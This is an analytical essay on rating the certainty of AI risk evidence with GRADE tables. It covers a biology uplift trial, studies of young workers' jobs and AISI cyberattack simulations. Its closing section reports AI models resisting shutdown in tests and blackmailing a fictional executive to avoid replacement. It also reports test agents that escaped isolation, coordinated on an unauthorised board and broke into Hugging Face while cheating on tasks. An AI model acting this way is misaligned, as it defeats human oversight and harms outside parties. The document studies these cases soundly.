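The apparent benefit of AI shrinks as the outcome gets closer to harm, and the trial can't distinguish between two possible reasons. One is that AI gives people knowledge but not the skill to use it, and participants in both groups did name YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource. The other is that harder outcomes have fewer successes, so chance affects the result more.

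Each row of the table therefore needs to name the exact outcome. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, describes the core tasks as those "necessary to synthesize a virus from scratch". This accurately describes the skills involved, but the trial left out much of what a real attempt would require. The organisers provided a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants practised the tasks separately rather than as one project. The cloning task was also easier than it would be in a real attempt. But someone planning an attack might have more time or training than the participants, or accomplices with experience.

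These gaps affect the ratio in different ways. If AI also helped people obtain materials, the laboratory result would understate AI's total effect. If most people couldn't obtain materials with or without AI, extra laboratory skill would lead to few extra attacks. So a claim about attacks that rests on this trial would lose at least two more levels for indirectness and end at very low certainty.

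### A baseline that nobody has measured

A policymaker would still want a row for deliberate biological attacks. Filling it requires the risk of an attack without AI, which nobody has measured. Large attacks are too rare for historical counts to give a useful estimate. By the rule of thumb for zero events, even a century without one would rule out only an annual risk above about 3%.

Expert forecasts are the nearest available substitute. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but a quarter of them said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. Learning the trial's results lowered the median only slightly, to 0.2%.

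Even a perfect forecast of this kind would be the wrong baseline, because it includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks and describes a world in which people already have AI. The table on compression stockings had a similar fault, because its baselines averaged in people who wore the stockings.

Suppose an author uses the forecasts anyway and multiplies them by the ratio for a typical laboratory task.

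| Assumed risk in one year | Change with a ratio of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |
|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.002 percentage points more (0.001 fewer to 0.008 more) |
| 0.3% | 0.13 percentage points more (0.08 fewer to 0.49 more) |
| 1% | 0.42 percentage points more (0.26 fewer to 1.62 more) |

The best estimate in the bottom row is 200 times the one in the top row, entirely because the two rows assume different baselines. The choice of laboratory ratio also matters, because using 0.79 from the core sequence would make every row show AI preventing outbreaks, which nothing in the trial supports.

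The forecasters themselves did not carry the laboratory ratio straight over. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a new trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a fivefold effect. The median forecast for an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which is only a little more than double. A simple formula could produce that answer:

outbreak ratio = 1 + *s* × (laboratory ratio − 1)

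Here *s* is the share of outbreak risk that rises in proportion to novices' success in the laboratory. A laboratory ratio of 5 and an outbreak ratio of 2.3 give an *s* of about one third. With that value, a laboratory ratio of 1.42 would raise outbreak risk by a factor of 1.14, from 0.3% to 0.34%. Nobody asked the forecasters for *s*, and they may have had other reasons for their answers, such as thinking that better results for novices suggested AI would help experts too. But multiplying the baseline by the full laboratory ratio assumes that *s* equals 1.

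An author has three ways to handle the row. Rows for assumed baselines show how strongly the answer depends on the assumption, and the separate rows for low-risk and high-risk travellers are a precedent. But the travellers' baselines came from counts of clots, and the ratio came from trials that measured clots. Here both numbers would be borrowed, and the standard layout would make them look as reliable as the rest of the table.

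If the table reports only the laboratory outcomes, all its numbers come from the trial, but it omits the outcome people read it for. Busy readers would probably draw their own conclusions about that outcome, and some would take "14 fewer per 1,000" to mean that AI makes attacks less likely.

An empty row, like the one for long-term hearing loss, is the best of the three options, provided it comes with an explanation of why the number is missing. For readers who need a figure for planning, a separate box can list the forecasts as the forecasters gave them, labelled as opinion and not multiplied by a laboratory ratio. The finished table would look like this.

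| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) | Difference per 1,000 novices | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice completes three core tasks in eight weeks (153 people, 1 trial) | 66 per 1,000 | 52 per 1,000 (16 to 173) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 14 fewer (50 fewer to 107 more) | Moderate that mid-2025 models added less than 15 percentage points (a) |
| Novice completes a typical single task (same trial) | 184 per 1,000 | 261 per 1,000 (136 to 482) | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 77 more (48 fewer to 298 more) | Low that mid-2025 models helped (b) |
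| Deliberate biological attack | Not measured | Not measured | Not estimable | Not estimable | Not rated (c) |

Explanations:

- (a) Lowered one level for imprecision, because only nine people completed the tasks. The interval does not rule out a doubling. Certainty about models of late 2026 is low or very low, and they probably help more.
- (b) Lowered one level for imprecision, because the interval includes a fall of a quarter, and one level because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial. The baseline is the success rate without AI on the middle task of five.
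- (c) No study measures the risk of an attack with or without AI. The trial used a harmless virus and left out other steps that an attacker would need.

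## Young workers' employment as a row of conflicting studies

The laboratory trial gave the table a single ratio, but the many studies of AI and young people's jobs have not produced an agreed one. None of the studies below randomized anyone's use of AI, and they measure different outcomes in different countries. An official could find a careful study reporting a 19% shortfall in young workers' employment and an equally careful one reporting no effect.

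### The gap in American payroll records

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how far language models could take over or speed up the tasks in a job. They compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

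Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall came from slower hiring, since young workers did not leave or lose exposed jobs at a higher rate.

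A GRADE table would also give an absolute effect. About 57% of the young workers in the sample had exposed jobs in November 2022, which gives the following counts.

| Jobs held by workers aged 22 to 25 | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups | 570 | 507 | 63 fewer |
| Three least exposed groups | 430 | 473 | 43 more |
| All occupations | 1,000 | 980 | 20 fewer |

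With 10% growth, the exposed groups would have reached 627 jobs, so the 19% shortfall is 120 jobs per 1,000 young workers. The net loss is only 20. The larger figure depends on the assumption that, without AI, exposed jobs would have grown as fast as less exposed jobs. But if a graduate who would have become a programmer takes a less exposed job instead, that move lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises the growth rate used for comparison.

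Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 17.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 25.0). Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced it to 9.1 points (19.5 lower to 1.3 higher). It's hard to know which figure to prefer, because the adjustment may remove a rival cause, such as the pandemic's damage to education, or part of AI's own effect. AI is good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job.

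The gap is also much smaller in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, at 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024 (interval from 5.5 lower to 1.1 higher), compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but disagree on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than the rest. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference.

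### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Exposure ratings describe what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not anyone there uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) measured actual use in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Their latest survey, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024. They compared chatbot users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release.

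They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment fell in several of the exposed Danish occupations, as it had in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The estimates rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point in the early-career share of jobs.

Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that AI adoption explains at most a small fraction of the decline. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and multiplying that share by 0.33 percentage points gives an upper limit of 0.14 points. This is nearly a quarter of the total fall of about 0.6 points, which is more than "small" suggests.

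The comparison could also miss some of AI's effect. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where employers did nothing to promote them. Some employers may also have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to do the work later, which would reduce hiring in both groups. 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* reports that Brynjolfsson's team now accepts that meaningful effects of AI may have begun as late as 2024. If so, the Danish records end too early to include more than the first year of those effects.

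### Remote work as a rival explanation

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains the decline in junior hiring better than AI does. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. The occupations most exposed to AI are also largely those that people can do from home (the rank correlation is 0.77), so a study of AI alone could attribute the effect of remote work to AI.

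The study used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. Within firms, each additional standard deviation of AI exposure was associated with a fall of 1.59 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. Adding remote work to the same regression reduced the AI figure to 0.45 points. The remote-work figure changed much less, from 1.88 to 1.57 points.

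Brynjolfsson and colleagues then added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their own payroll regression. The gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. They attribute the disagreement to the data, since Lambert and Schindler mostly used online CVs and defined juniors by role, while the payroll study defines them by age.

This disagreement is the main reason AI's effect is uncertain. One possible objection to Lambert and Schindler is that when two causes affect the same occupations, a regression tends to attribute the effect to the one measured more accurately. They simulated this problem and found that even very noisy AI ratings would seldom cause AI's effect to be attributed to remote work. But the simulations assumed random errors, and ratings of what AI could do may differ systematically from what firms do with it.

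The timing of the decline doesn't settle its cause either. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the decline began about six months before ChatGPT's release and suspects remote work caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues agree that employment in exposed jobs was already falling after a pandemic boom. But that boom had unwound by late 2022, and young workers' employment in those jobs kept falling for more than three years. The European Central Bank, as quoted in *The Capability Transfer* (2026), says there isn't enough evidence to blame either cause specifically.

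*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American graduates. This is compatible with the payroll gap, because unemployment figures exclude graduates who settle for less exposed jobs or stop looking for work.

### A pooled number

A reviewer who still wants a single figure might combine the American gap of 17.9 points with the Danish result for total hours at workplaces, which was zero, give or take 2%. Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of studies, has two common methods. A fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and gives more weight to precise studies. A random-effects model allows the true effect to vary between studies and weights them almost equally when they disagree strongly.

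| Method | Pooled change in employment (95% confidence interval) | What a hurried reader would take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed effect | 1.3% lower (3.3% lower to 0.6% higher) | AI has made almost no difference |
| Random effects | 8.6% lower (26% lower to 9% higher) | AI has probably cost about one job in 12 |

Neither figure describes any group of workers, because one input covers people in their early twenties and the other covers staff of all ages. The American study compares occupations, whereas the Danish one compares workplaces within the same occupations. Readers could not tell any of this from the finished row alone. The choice of method alone also multiplies the estimate by more than six.

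### One row for each country and outcome

Separate rows keep each result with its own comparison. None can start above low certainty, because the studies are not randomized.

| Place and outcome | Comparison | Data up to | Result | Certainty that AI caused the result, or made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: employment at ages 22 to 25 in exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | June 2026 | 19% below keeping pace | Very low |
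| Denmark: early-career share of jobs | Workplaces that did not encourage chatbots | December 2024 | No difference; more than a third of a point excluded | Low |
| Denmark: earnings of chatbot users | Non-users | December 2024 | No difference; more than 2% excluded | Low |
| Four countries: junior share of new hires | Less exposed occupations, allowing for remote work | 2025 | 0.45 points lower per standard deviation of exposure | Very low |
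| United States: unemployment of recent graduates | Relative to others | 2026 | No significant increase | Low at most |

This version is the most accurate, and it suits an evidence profile. In a summary table, though, it would use five of the seven rows that Cochrane allows on one of the four risks. A hurried reader might stop at the 19% in the first row, or count one bad result against four mild ones and conclude that the mild ones outweigh it. Such a count would treat Danish earnings as evidence against a fall in American hiring. Readers would also have to combine nearly all of the table's cells, and combining cells is where participants in Vitlov and colleagues' study made most of their mistakes.

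### Rating evidence without a pooled estimate

*Rating the certainty in evidence in the absence of a single estimate of effect* (Murad, Mustafa and colleagues, 2017) gives GRADE's advice for this situation. It keeps the five reasons for lowering a rating but replaces the statistics a meta-analysis would supply with explicit judgements. The right-hand column applies this advice to the claim that AI has reduced young workers' employment in exposed jobs.

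| Reason | What raters do without a pooled estimate | Judgement on the employment studies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Judge the studies that contribute most of the evidence together | Confounding is likely, but the low starting level already allows for it |
| Inconsistency | Compare the direction and, above all, the size of the effects | Serious: allowing for remote work removes about 70% of AI's apparent effect in the hiring data and 15% in the payroll data |
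| Indirectness | Judge how far the studies as a whole differ from the question | Some concern: most studies rate what AI could do, not what employers use it for |
| Imprecision | Add up the participants or events, and check whether the largest studies' intervals include both no effect and an important one | Borderline: the payroll interval excludes zero until education enters the regression |
| Publication bias | Suspect it when the evidence consists only of small studies with positive results | Undetected: large studies have reported null results |

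Downgrading one level for inconsistency takes the rating from low to very low, the lowest possible. The studies conflict on how much of the link between AI exposure and junior jobs remains after adjusting for remote work. The Danish earnings result is not part of this inconsistency, because earnings and employment can move separately.

GRADE allows raters to raise a rating when there is a dose-response pattern, and some might want to do so here. The payroll decline was sharpest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in states where they use it most. The pattern across occupations is the stronger evidence, since remote work does not obviously explain it. States with heavy AI use probably also have more remote work, so the pattern across states adds little. Neither pattern seems enough to raise the rating while the conflict over the main estimate is unresolved.

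### The narrative row

For a summary table that covers several risks, a narrative row is the best of the three versions.

| Outcome | Evidence | Effect | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI | Non-randomized studies of payrolls, workplaces and new hires in five countries | Not pooled. In the United States, employment at ages 22 to 25 was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. In Denmark, early-career jobs declined no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. Researchers disagree on how much of the decline in junior hiring comes from AI and how much from remote work. | Very low that AI caused the decline (a) |

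Explanation (a):

- Starts at low (no randomization); lowered one level for inconsistency, because allowing for remote work removes most of AI's apparent effect in hiring data but little of it in US payroll data.
- Data run to June 2026 (US payrolls), 2025 (hiring) and December 2024 (Denmark); the rating concerns AI as the cause, not whether employment fell.

GRADE has one certainty cell per row, so without the second line, a reader who sees "very low" beside a 19% gap may well think the gap itself is in doubt. The payroll records leave little doubt that it exists at the firms in the sample.

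A hurried reader will still remember the 19%, because it is the only percentage in the row. The 2023 trial found that readers liked narrative rows, but it did not establish that they remember the words around the numbers. Printing the range as "0% to 19%" would be worse, because it looks like a confidence interval and readers may take the middle. The economist Jed Kolko, quoted by 6abc, called this research "collectively inconclusive". Using that phrase as the entry would be safe, but it would hide the difference between studies that found no effect and studies that found large effects but differ on the cause.

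### When new data arrive

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' headline figure for the United States was 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025, and it is now 19%. The two earlier figures came from regressions that allowed for shocks to individual firms, whereas the latest comes from a simpler comparison with less exposed jobs. On that simpler measure, the July 2025 figure was 15%, so the gap widened by four points in about a year. The other two points of the apparent rise from 13% to 19% come from the change of method.

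An author who updates the row should recalculate the old figure with the new method where possible and mention any change of measure in the explanation. If the gap is 22% in the next release, the effect cell and the date need to change, but the rating doesn't, because a wider gap would not by itself show whether AI or remote work is responsible.

Raters should reconsider the first line of the explanation when a study addresses the disagreement. The most useful study would measure AI use and remote work at the same firms, with hiring records for 2025 and 2026. If junior hiring fell faster at firms that adopted AI than at non-adopters with similar remote-work policies, and the payroll and hiring data then agreed, raters could remove the downgrade for inconsistency, which would raise the rating to low. If junior hiring still looked alike at adopters and non-adopters, raters should write in the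 row that AI adoption may make little or no difference to a firm's junior hiring, also with low certainty. That result would not rule out a general freeze on junior hiring in anticipation of AI, which would affect both groups of firms.

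## Cyberattack tests as a row without a control group

The employment studies all compared one group with another, but most tests of AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks have no comparison group. Testers give a model a task and count how often it succeeds.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a test of this kind called *The Last Ones*. The model starts already inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a chain of 32 steps to reach protected data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. A second simulation, *Cooling Tower*, focuses on the systems that control industrial equipment.

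According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps in The Last Ones form nine milestones, so testers can score partial progress. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in April 2026. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. They updated that assessment in August (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

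| Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts completed | Exact 95% interval | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | Shown only in a chart |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | Shown only in a chart |
| Kimi K3 | July, updated August | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% | 17 |
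| The most capable closed models (unnamed) | July, updated August | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 26% to 88% and 35% to 93% | 28.5 |

The two unnamed models may be GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, which placed first and second on this simulation, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*.

The intervals are calculated from the probability of each possible number of successes in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in about 2.5% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely. A result of 3 out of 10 is therefore compatible with any true rate between 7% and 65%.

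With intervals this wide, most differences between models are uncertain. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, Fisher's exact test (a standard method for small counts) gives a 37% probability of a gap at least as wide as 3 against 6. For Kimi K3 and the model that completed 7 attempts, the probability of a gap at least as wide as theirs is about 2%.

### Filling in the standard columns

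The April result looks like this in the columns of a summary-of-findings table.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Model completes the 32-step simulated attack |
| Participants (studies) | No people; 10 attempts on one simulated network |
| Risk without AI | No comparison group |
| Risk with AI | 30% (7% to 65%) |
| Relative effect | Not estimable |
| Difference per 1,000 | Not estimable |
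| Certainty | Depends on the claim |

None of the three possible baselines can replace the missing control group. If no model is running, nothing attacks the network, so the baseline is zero and the ratio is undefined. Using the April version as the baseline for the May version gives a ratio of 2.0 (0.68 to 5.9), but that measures progress between two versions of a product. The 20 hours for a human expert is an estimate of time, not a success rate. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give the simulation to people of a stated skill level, some with the model and some without it.

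Some claims don't need a control group. One is that the model carried out the simulated attack, since the network would not have been breached on its own. Similarly, no control group is needed to attribute colon perforations after colonoscopy to the procedure.

A control group would matter for the claim that the model gives attackers a capability they lacked. A criminal group with a skilled hacker may already be able to take over a network like this one, in which case AI might mainly make the attack cheaper. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time would cost. However, neither of those models had finished the simulation when AISI tested Mythos Preview in April.

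### Ten attempts on one network

More attempts would narrow the interval. For a margin of 10 percentage points either side of a 30% success rate, the usual formula gives

attempts = 1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81

At $85 each, these would cost about $7,000, compared with $1.9 million for the laboratory trial with novices. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops a test once its result is precise or stable enough.

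However, 81 attempts on one network would reveal little about any other network. The interval covers only variation between attempts by the same model under the same conditions. In May the newer Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 on The Last Ones. Pooling the two gives 9 of 20, or 45% (23% to 68%). This interval is narrower, but it treats 20 attempts on two networks as if each were on a different network. AISI considers comparisons between models on these simulations weaker evidence than those on its 70 shorter tasks, because it has so few simulations.

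The success rate per attempt also differs from the success rate per attacker. If attempts are independent and each has a 30% chance of success, an attacker with five attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success. The same calculation at the limits of the interval gives a range of 29% to more than 99%. The simulation has no penalty for setting off alarms, but in a real company a failed first attempt might alert defenders, who would then stop the second.

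The average number of steps uses more of the data than a count of completions, but it is harder to interpret. Steps differ in difficulty, and a model that stalls at step 22 has not reached the protected data. Nobody has set a minimal important difference for steps. AISI adds that a stall may come from a lack of hacking skill or from an inability to sustain a long plan, and the step count doesn't show which.

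### GRADE tables that have no treatment effect

Medical researchers also need to report findings that don't compare treatments. *GRADE Guidelines 30* (Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues) notes that raters have applied GRADE to prognosis and to diagnostic tests, and it extends GRADE to the outputs of mathematical models.

A prognosis table is the closest fit. It reports what happens to one group over a stated period, such as the share of stroke patients who have another stroke within a year, and it has no ratio. Observational studies can start at high certainty because there is no second group that might have differed from the outset. The cyber row can also report a single rate with its interval, with the token limit in place of the follow-up period. Both limits affect the result: more patients have a second stroke in five years than in one, and AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving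 up to the limit of 100 million tokens. But a prognosis study also needs patients who represent the people in the question, and one simulated network is a poor sample of companies.

Tables for diagnostic tests report sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Reviewers then apply both to an assumed number of ill people. If 100 people in 1,000 are ill, a test with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity finds 90 of them, misses 10 and gives 180 healthy people a false alarm.

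The simulation is a kind of diagnostic test for models that could attack real networks. A false alarm would be a model that completes it but fails against real defences, and a missed case would be one that fails it but could succeed on a real network. AISI warned of a similar problem in April, when Mythos Preview failed *Cooling Tower* after getting stuck in its ordinary IT sections. That failure showed little about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. Counting such errors would require an independent measure of what many models can do to real networks. AISI plans to track how AI performs on real systems, but the accuracy columns would be empty until enough results exist.

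When evidence comes from a model, Brozek and colleagues separate doubts about the model's inputs from doubts about the model itself. They advise researchers to first describe an ideal target model, which would best represent the real situation, and then compare existing models with it. They wrote this for mathematical models, but the comparison also works for a simulated network.

| Feature | Real network | The Last Ones | Likely effect on the success rate |
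|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The attacker has to get in | The attacker starts inside | Too high |
| Defences | Staff and software may respond | None | Too high |
| Alarms | A mistake may end the attack | No penalty | Too high |
| Weaknesses | May not form a complete path | The designers built in a complete path | Too high |
| Attacker's resources | May include a larger budget and human help | 100 million tokens and no human help | Too low |

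Brozek and colleagues want researchers to describe the ideal first so that the available data don't determine the model. An author can use this comparison with the ideal as an explanation below the table. It is more informative than the word "indirectness" because it shows which differences matter and in which direction.

Later evidence suggests that defences make a large difference. The security company Irregular tested a newer OpenAI model on different tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model scored 52% for evasion, which a simulation with no penalty for alarms can't test. That was almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although overall capability had risen sharply.

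### A review that adapts GRADE and one that declines it

Two literature reviews from 2026 took opposite approaches to GRADE. Both are about research on AI systems, and neither is a risk assessment.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 2,289 studies of routing, which is how an AI system decides which of its components, models or agents should handle a piece of work. The review adapted GRADE's five reasons for downgrading to machine-learning research. Its methods section starts descriptive findings at high certainty and performance comparisons at low, but the caption of its certainty table starts every rating at high.

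The table below condenses theirs. The third column shows how many levels their stated concerns would remove, and the last column shows the result of applying the rule from their methods section to the comparisons.

| Finding | Published rating | Levels lowered from high | Rating if comparisons start at low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most systems choose one option instead of blending several | Moderate | 1 | Not a performance comparison |
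| Different kinds of system report different failures | Low | 2 | Not a performance comparison |
| Two ways of delegating work to agents are growing fastest | Low | 2 | Not a performance comparison |
| Inside a model, blending components more often brings reported gains in quality and less often savings in computing | Low | 2 | Very low |
| The same pattern holds when a system chooses between models | Very low | 3 | Very low |
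| An AI coordinator less often brings reported savings than a search for the best workflow | Very low | 3 | Very low |
| Across all approaches, quality gains and savings are inversely related | Very low | 3 | Very low |
| Remedies transfer from one kind of system to another | Very low | 3 | Very low |

All the published ratings fit the caption. The rule in the methods section would change only the fourth row, which Mai and colleagues call their best-supported comparison. Every comparison would then have the same rating, very low. They also describe certainty about the reported failures as moderate in the text but rate it low in the table.

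The table has no effect column, so readers can't see how large any difference is. The numbers for the fourth row are elsewhere in the review. Among studies of blended or merged components that reported on quality, 92% claimed an improvement, compared with 79% for the standard approach. For computing savings, the shares were 43% and 61%. These figures would fit in a cell and help readers more than the word "low" alone.

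It's also unclear which claim the ratings apply to. The fourth finding is worded as a statement about what studies report. Flaws in those studies' experiments do little to weaken that statement, because a flawed study can still report an improvement. They matter a great deal to the claim that blending improves quality. Mai and colleagues lower the rating for risk of bias, as if they were rating the claim about quality, but the finding they print is about what studies report.

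Some of the explanations are good. The reason given for doubt about the fastest-growing approaches is that each had only two studies in the earlier of the two years compared, and a reader can judge how much that matters. The first row loses a level for "indirectness", but its explanation doesn't identify what is indirect, and the rest of it describes how carefully the reviewers checked their data. The concerns are useful to a reader, but the certainty levels add little to them.

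Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, did not rate the certainty of their evidence. They analysed 11,628 records of medical research on language models and measured the time between a model's release and the publication of a study about it. The average delay rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026. They marked the certainty item in a standard reporting checklist for systematic reviews as not applicable, reasoning that GRADE rates an effect estimate and they had not estimated one. They reported confidence intervals instead.

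Their position is reasonable for simple counts, such as the 84 randomized trials they found. But they also compare types of study, and GRADE's definition of certainty covers associations as well as treatment effects. Comparing medians, they estimate that randomized trials examined models 4.6 quarters older than other empirical studies, with an interval from 3.6 to 5.6. A regression based on averages put the difference at 1.6 quarters, and it was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

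The interval doesn't account for that disagreement between methods or for missing data. Data are missing because the researchers could measure the delay only when a title or abstract named a model, which 69% of the trials but only 36% of the preprints did. Bin Tareaf and colleagues discuss this among their limitations, but a reader who looks only at their table of main results sees a fairly precise number. A short explanation beside the number would have helped, even without a GRADE rating.

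### A usable row for the cyber test

The cyber row needs a rate, which Mai and colleagues' table lacks, explanations, which Bin Tareaf and colleagues' table lacks, and a separate rating for each claim. The version below uses the May result for Mythos Preview. Authors can replace the model and numbers as new results appear, but the reasons for doubt about real networks will stay the same until testers add defenders, as AISI plans to do.

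| Outcome | Conditions | Success rate (95% interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model completes a simulated 32-step attack | Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 version; 10 attempts on one undefended network; 100 million tokens each; starts inside | 60% (26% to 88%) | High that it can; moderate that it succeeds in more than a fifth of attempts (a) |
| Model takes over a small, weakly defended real network | Starts inside | Not measured | Moderate that it can (b) |
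| Model takes over a well-defended real network | Not tested | Not measured | Not rated (c) |
| Harm from cyberattacks carried out by AI | Not tested | Not measured | Not rated (d) |

Explanations:

- (a) Ratings start at high, as for prognosis, because the claims don't compare groups. One completed attempt is enough to show that the model can finish the simulation. The claim about its success rate loses one level for imprecision, because there were only ten attempts.
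- (b) Lowered one level for indirectness. The designers built a complete attack path into the simulated network, and a real network may not have one.
- (c) The simulation had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms.
- (d) A success rate in a simulation does not measure how often people would use the model for attacks or how much damage they would do. Evidence on harm has to come from real incidents.

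## Claims about loss of control that leave cells empty

Nobody has counted how often AI agents attack real computer systems, but it has happened. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Warnings about loss of control often combine incidents like this with two other kinds of claim, which makes three in all:

- AI systems have disobeyed shutdown instructions in laboratory tests.
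- AI agents have acted outside their authorization on real systems.
- A future AI system could escape human control with catastrophic results.

In one paragraph of its executive summary, the United Nations panel reports that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratories to avoid shutdown, and warns that weak risk management may lead to catastrophic outcomes. The claims about laboratory tests and real systems are existence claims, so one well-documented case can settle each of them without an effect size. The claim about catastrophe is a forecast of something nobody has observed.

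### Shutdown tests in the laboratory

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a test of 13 leading models by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which he considers the most comprehensive so far. The models were working on simple maths problems when they received notice that continuing would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of attempts.

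Those figures aren't evidence of disobedience, because nobody had told the models to accept shutdown. When the researchers added that instruction, the rate fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% after they explained that it should accept shutdown even if its task was unfinished. It fell to 2% only when they ranked shutdown above every other instruction.

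This comparison could fill GRADE's numerical columns. For Grok 4, the strictest wording cut the rate from 72% to 2%, a risk ratio of 0.03, or 700 fewer cases per 1,000 attempts. But that row would measure how well clearer instructions work, while the evidence that a model has disobeyed is the 72% rate alone.

The motive is harder to establish. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) ran the same test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning. It often treated the shutdown warning as part of a puzzle. Once the instructions made clear that accepting shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting, as did o3 and o4-mini. According to Thorstad, the models complied even when the stated purpose was to wipe them and install a more capable system. A model with a strong urge to survive should have resisted that.

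Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out self-preservation, and one reader of their post pointed to an Anthropic experiment that seems to support it. Most models in that experiment blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being replaced, even though the replacement didn't conflict with any goal they had been given. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

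Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models, possibly out of a general aversion to harming other agents. This outcome would need its own row, because a model that protects other models may still accept its own shutdown.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet during an internal cybersecurity test. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, where they obtained limited private data. The agents were running with reduced safeguards, and many had tasks that could not be solved as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat.

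Staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their instructions had allowed only one way of solving each task. Some agents recognised that attacking an outside company was beyond the scope of their task, but took part anyway.

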